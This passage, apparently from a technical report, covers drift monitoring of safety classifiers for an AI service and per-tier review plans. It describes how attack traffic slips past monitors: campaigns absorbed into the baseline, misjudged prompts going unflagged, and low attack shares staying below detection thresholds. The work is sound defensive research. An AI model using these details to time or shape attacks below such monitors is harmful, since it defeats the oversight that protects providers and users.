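Each repair consisted of labelling new examples, refitting the small models and checking that error rates were within five percentage points of their pre-campaign level. That is a generous margin for a security classifier. The share of unsafe items caught improved in only 44 of the 79 accepted repairs, so in many of the others the check mainly showed that performance was still within that margin.

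Repeated repairs created another problem, because after each one the researchers added the latest campaign to the monitor's definition of normal traffic. In two of the five sequences of campaigns they ran, the last campaign raised no alarm. In one of those two, more than half of the "normal" traffic was by then attack material. A provider could reduce this risk by also comparing traffic with a fixed sample from before release.

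All of this was simulated, with single English messages and only one campaign at a time. The method also needs access to the classifier's internal activations, so a company that uses someone else's classifier through an API usually can't apply it.

#### Score monitoring on four classifiers

Leong studied the simpler approach of watching only the scores. The monitor compares a window of recent scores with a reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

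**D = the largest value of |F(s) − G(s)| over all scores s.**

F(s) is the share of recent requests that score at most s, and G(s) is the same share in the reference sample. If 90% of reference requests score below 0.1 but only 60% of recent ones do, D is at least 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit set using unchanged traffic.

Leong ran 800 tests covering four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions. In each test, 500 harmless prompts came before 300 changed ones, most of them harmful. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every test, but Leong counted only 694 (86.8%) as valid detections. In the other tests, the alarm came before the change, or the monitor also raised one in a matching run with no change. With the smaller window, valid alarms came an average of about 40 requests after the change.

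This was an easy test, since the traffic went from harmless to mostly harmful in a single step. In a simulation with a constant mixture, about 20% of the traffic had to be changed for the monitor to detect it 80% of the time. Another method, which adds up small deviations over a long period, could detect a 4% share of changed traffic after about 930 requests, but its false alarms on varied traffic were inconsistent between runs.

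Score monitoring can also fail on the same prompts that the classifier misjudges. Leong tested this by streaming 22 altered prompts that DeBERTa had wrongly scored as safe. The monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because the scores looked like those of harmless prompts.

False alarms depended heavily on the reference sample. On a mixture of ordinary chat, code and creative writing, the false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on representative traffic reduced it to 2.6%. Providers should therefore calibrate drift alarms separately for each tier. If one monitor covers everyone, a new group of approved penetration testers could trigger it by doing their jobs. A real change in a small tier could also go undetected among the public traffic.

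### A monitoring plan for each tier

No automatic signal can replace people who read requests and decide whether the system was right. A provider could track the following in each tier:

| What to track | What a change may mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of sampled requests, both allowed and blocked | More misses or false blocks | Rare misses |
| Block rate | New kinds of work, a new attack or a faulty update | Harm that the classifier allows |
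| Appeals, and how many succeed | More false blocks | Users who give up |
| New members, the evidence they supplied and confirmed thefts | A different base rate | Insiders and undiscovered thefts |
| Drift alarms | A large change in requests | A few careful attackers |

A purely random sample is unlikely to find misses in a tier with few attackers. If 1 request in 30,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 3% chance of including one. Reviewers should look especially closely at requests that score between the strict and permissive thresholds, because the strict threshold would have blocked them.

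In the worked example, this band contains about 1,400 of the 300,000 requests from credential holders. Reviewers would read less than 0.5% of the tier's traffic and see every request that the public threshold would have blocked, including about two of the three harmful requests that the permissive threshold misses. They would still need a smaller random sample of the remaining requests, since some harmful requests score below both thresholds.

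Successful appeals show only the minimum share of blocks that were wrong. If a tier has 200 blocks in a month, users appeal 20 of them, and 15 appeals succeed, then at least 7.5% of the blocks were wrong. The true share could be much higher because most users didn't appeal. Reviewing a random sample of the other 180 blocks would give a better estimate. A drop in appeals may mean that the classifier has improved or that defenders have moved to another company's model.

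A tier's threshold becomes too permissive as more attackers obtain the credential. A provider can't count these attackers directly, but it can compare confirmed misuse among members who joined in different months or supplied different evidence. If most of the misuse comes from firms approved based on a website and a client reference, stricter requirements for that kind of approval would be better than a lower threshold for everyone.

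### When a valid test stops applying

A test can be honest, accurate and still irrelevant to the system now in use. Shajari expresses this with two conditions. A piece of evidence e supports an agent's authority at time t only if

**Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ),**

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. In Shajari's example, tests in calm markets may justify letting a trading agent act alone. If the market becomes chaotic, the test results are as genuine as before, but they no longer support that much freedom, even though nobody has changed the agent.

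The same can happen to a security threshold. Suppose a provider tests a red team tier with a model that can write exploits but can't run them, and then gives the model access to a network. The measured miss rate may still be correct, but each miss can now do more damage, so the old threshold may be too permissive. A provider should decide before release which changes will require new tests:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
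|---|---|
| New model, or new tools for an existing one | Error rates and adaptive tests in every tier that can use it |
| New classifier, threshold or written policy | Error rates, crossed tests and unverified-claim tests |
| New summarizer, memory or agent software | Unverified-claim tests and revocation tests |
| New admission rules or a new verification supplier | Tests with missing, expired, conflicting and revoked approvals |
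| Drift alarm, confirmed theft or newly reported attack | Adaptive tests in the affected tiers, after a review of recent requests |
| A fixed period with no known change | A smaller version of all the tests |

The fixed period is needed because attackers can change their methods without the provider noticing. For the other triggers, the provider has to decide what users may do while it repeats the tests. Putting a whole tier back on the strict threshold would be safe but would stop responders from doing work that the change didn't affect. Shajari's design instead records which conditions each piece of evidence depends on, and re-evaluates only the permissions that rely on a changed condition. If a model gains network access, for example, the provider could stop it from helping to run exploits but still let it explain malware.

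After a change, the provider can reuse earlier test results only if it recorded the model version, tools, access rules and type of traffic that each test covered. Without that record, it can't tell which results still apply and has to repeat every test.
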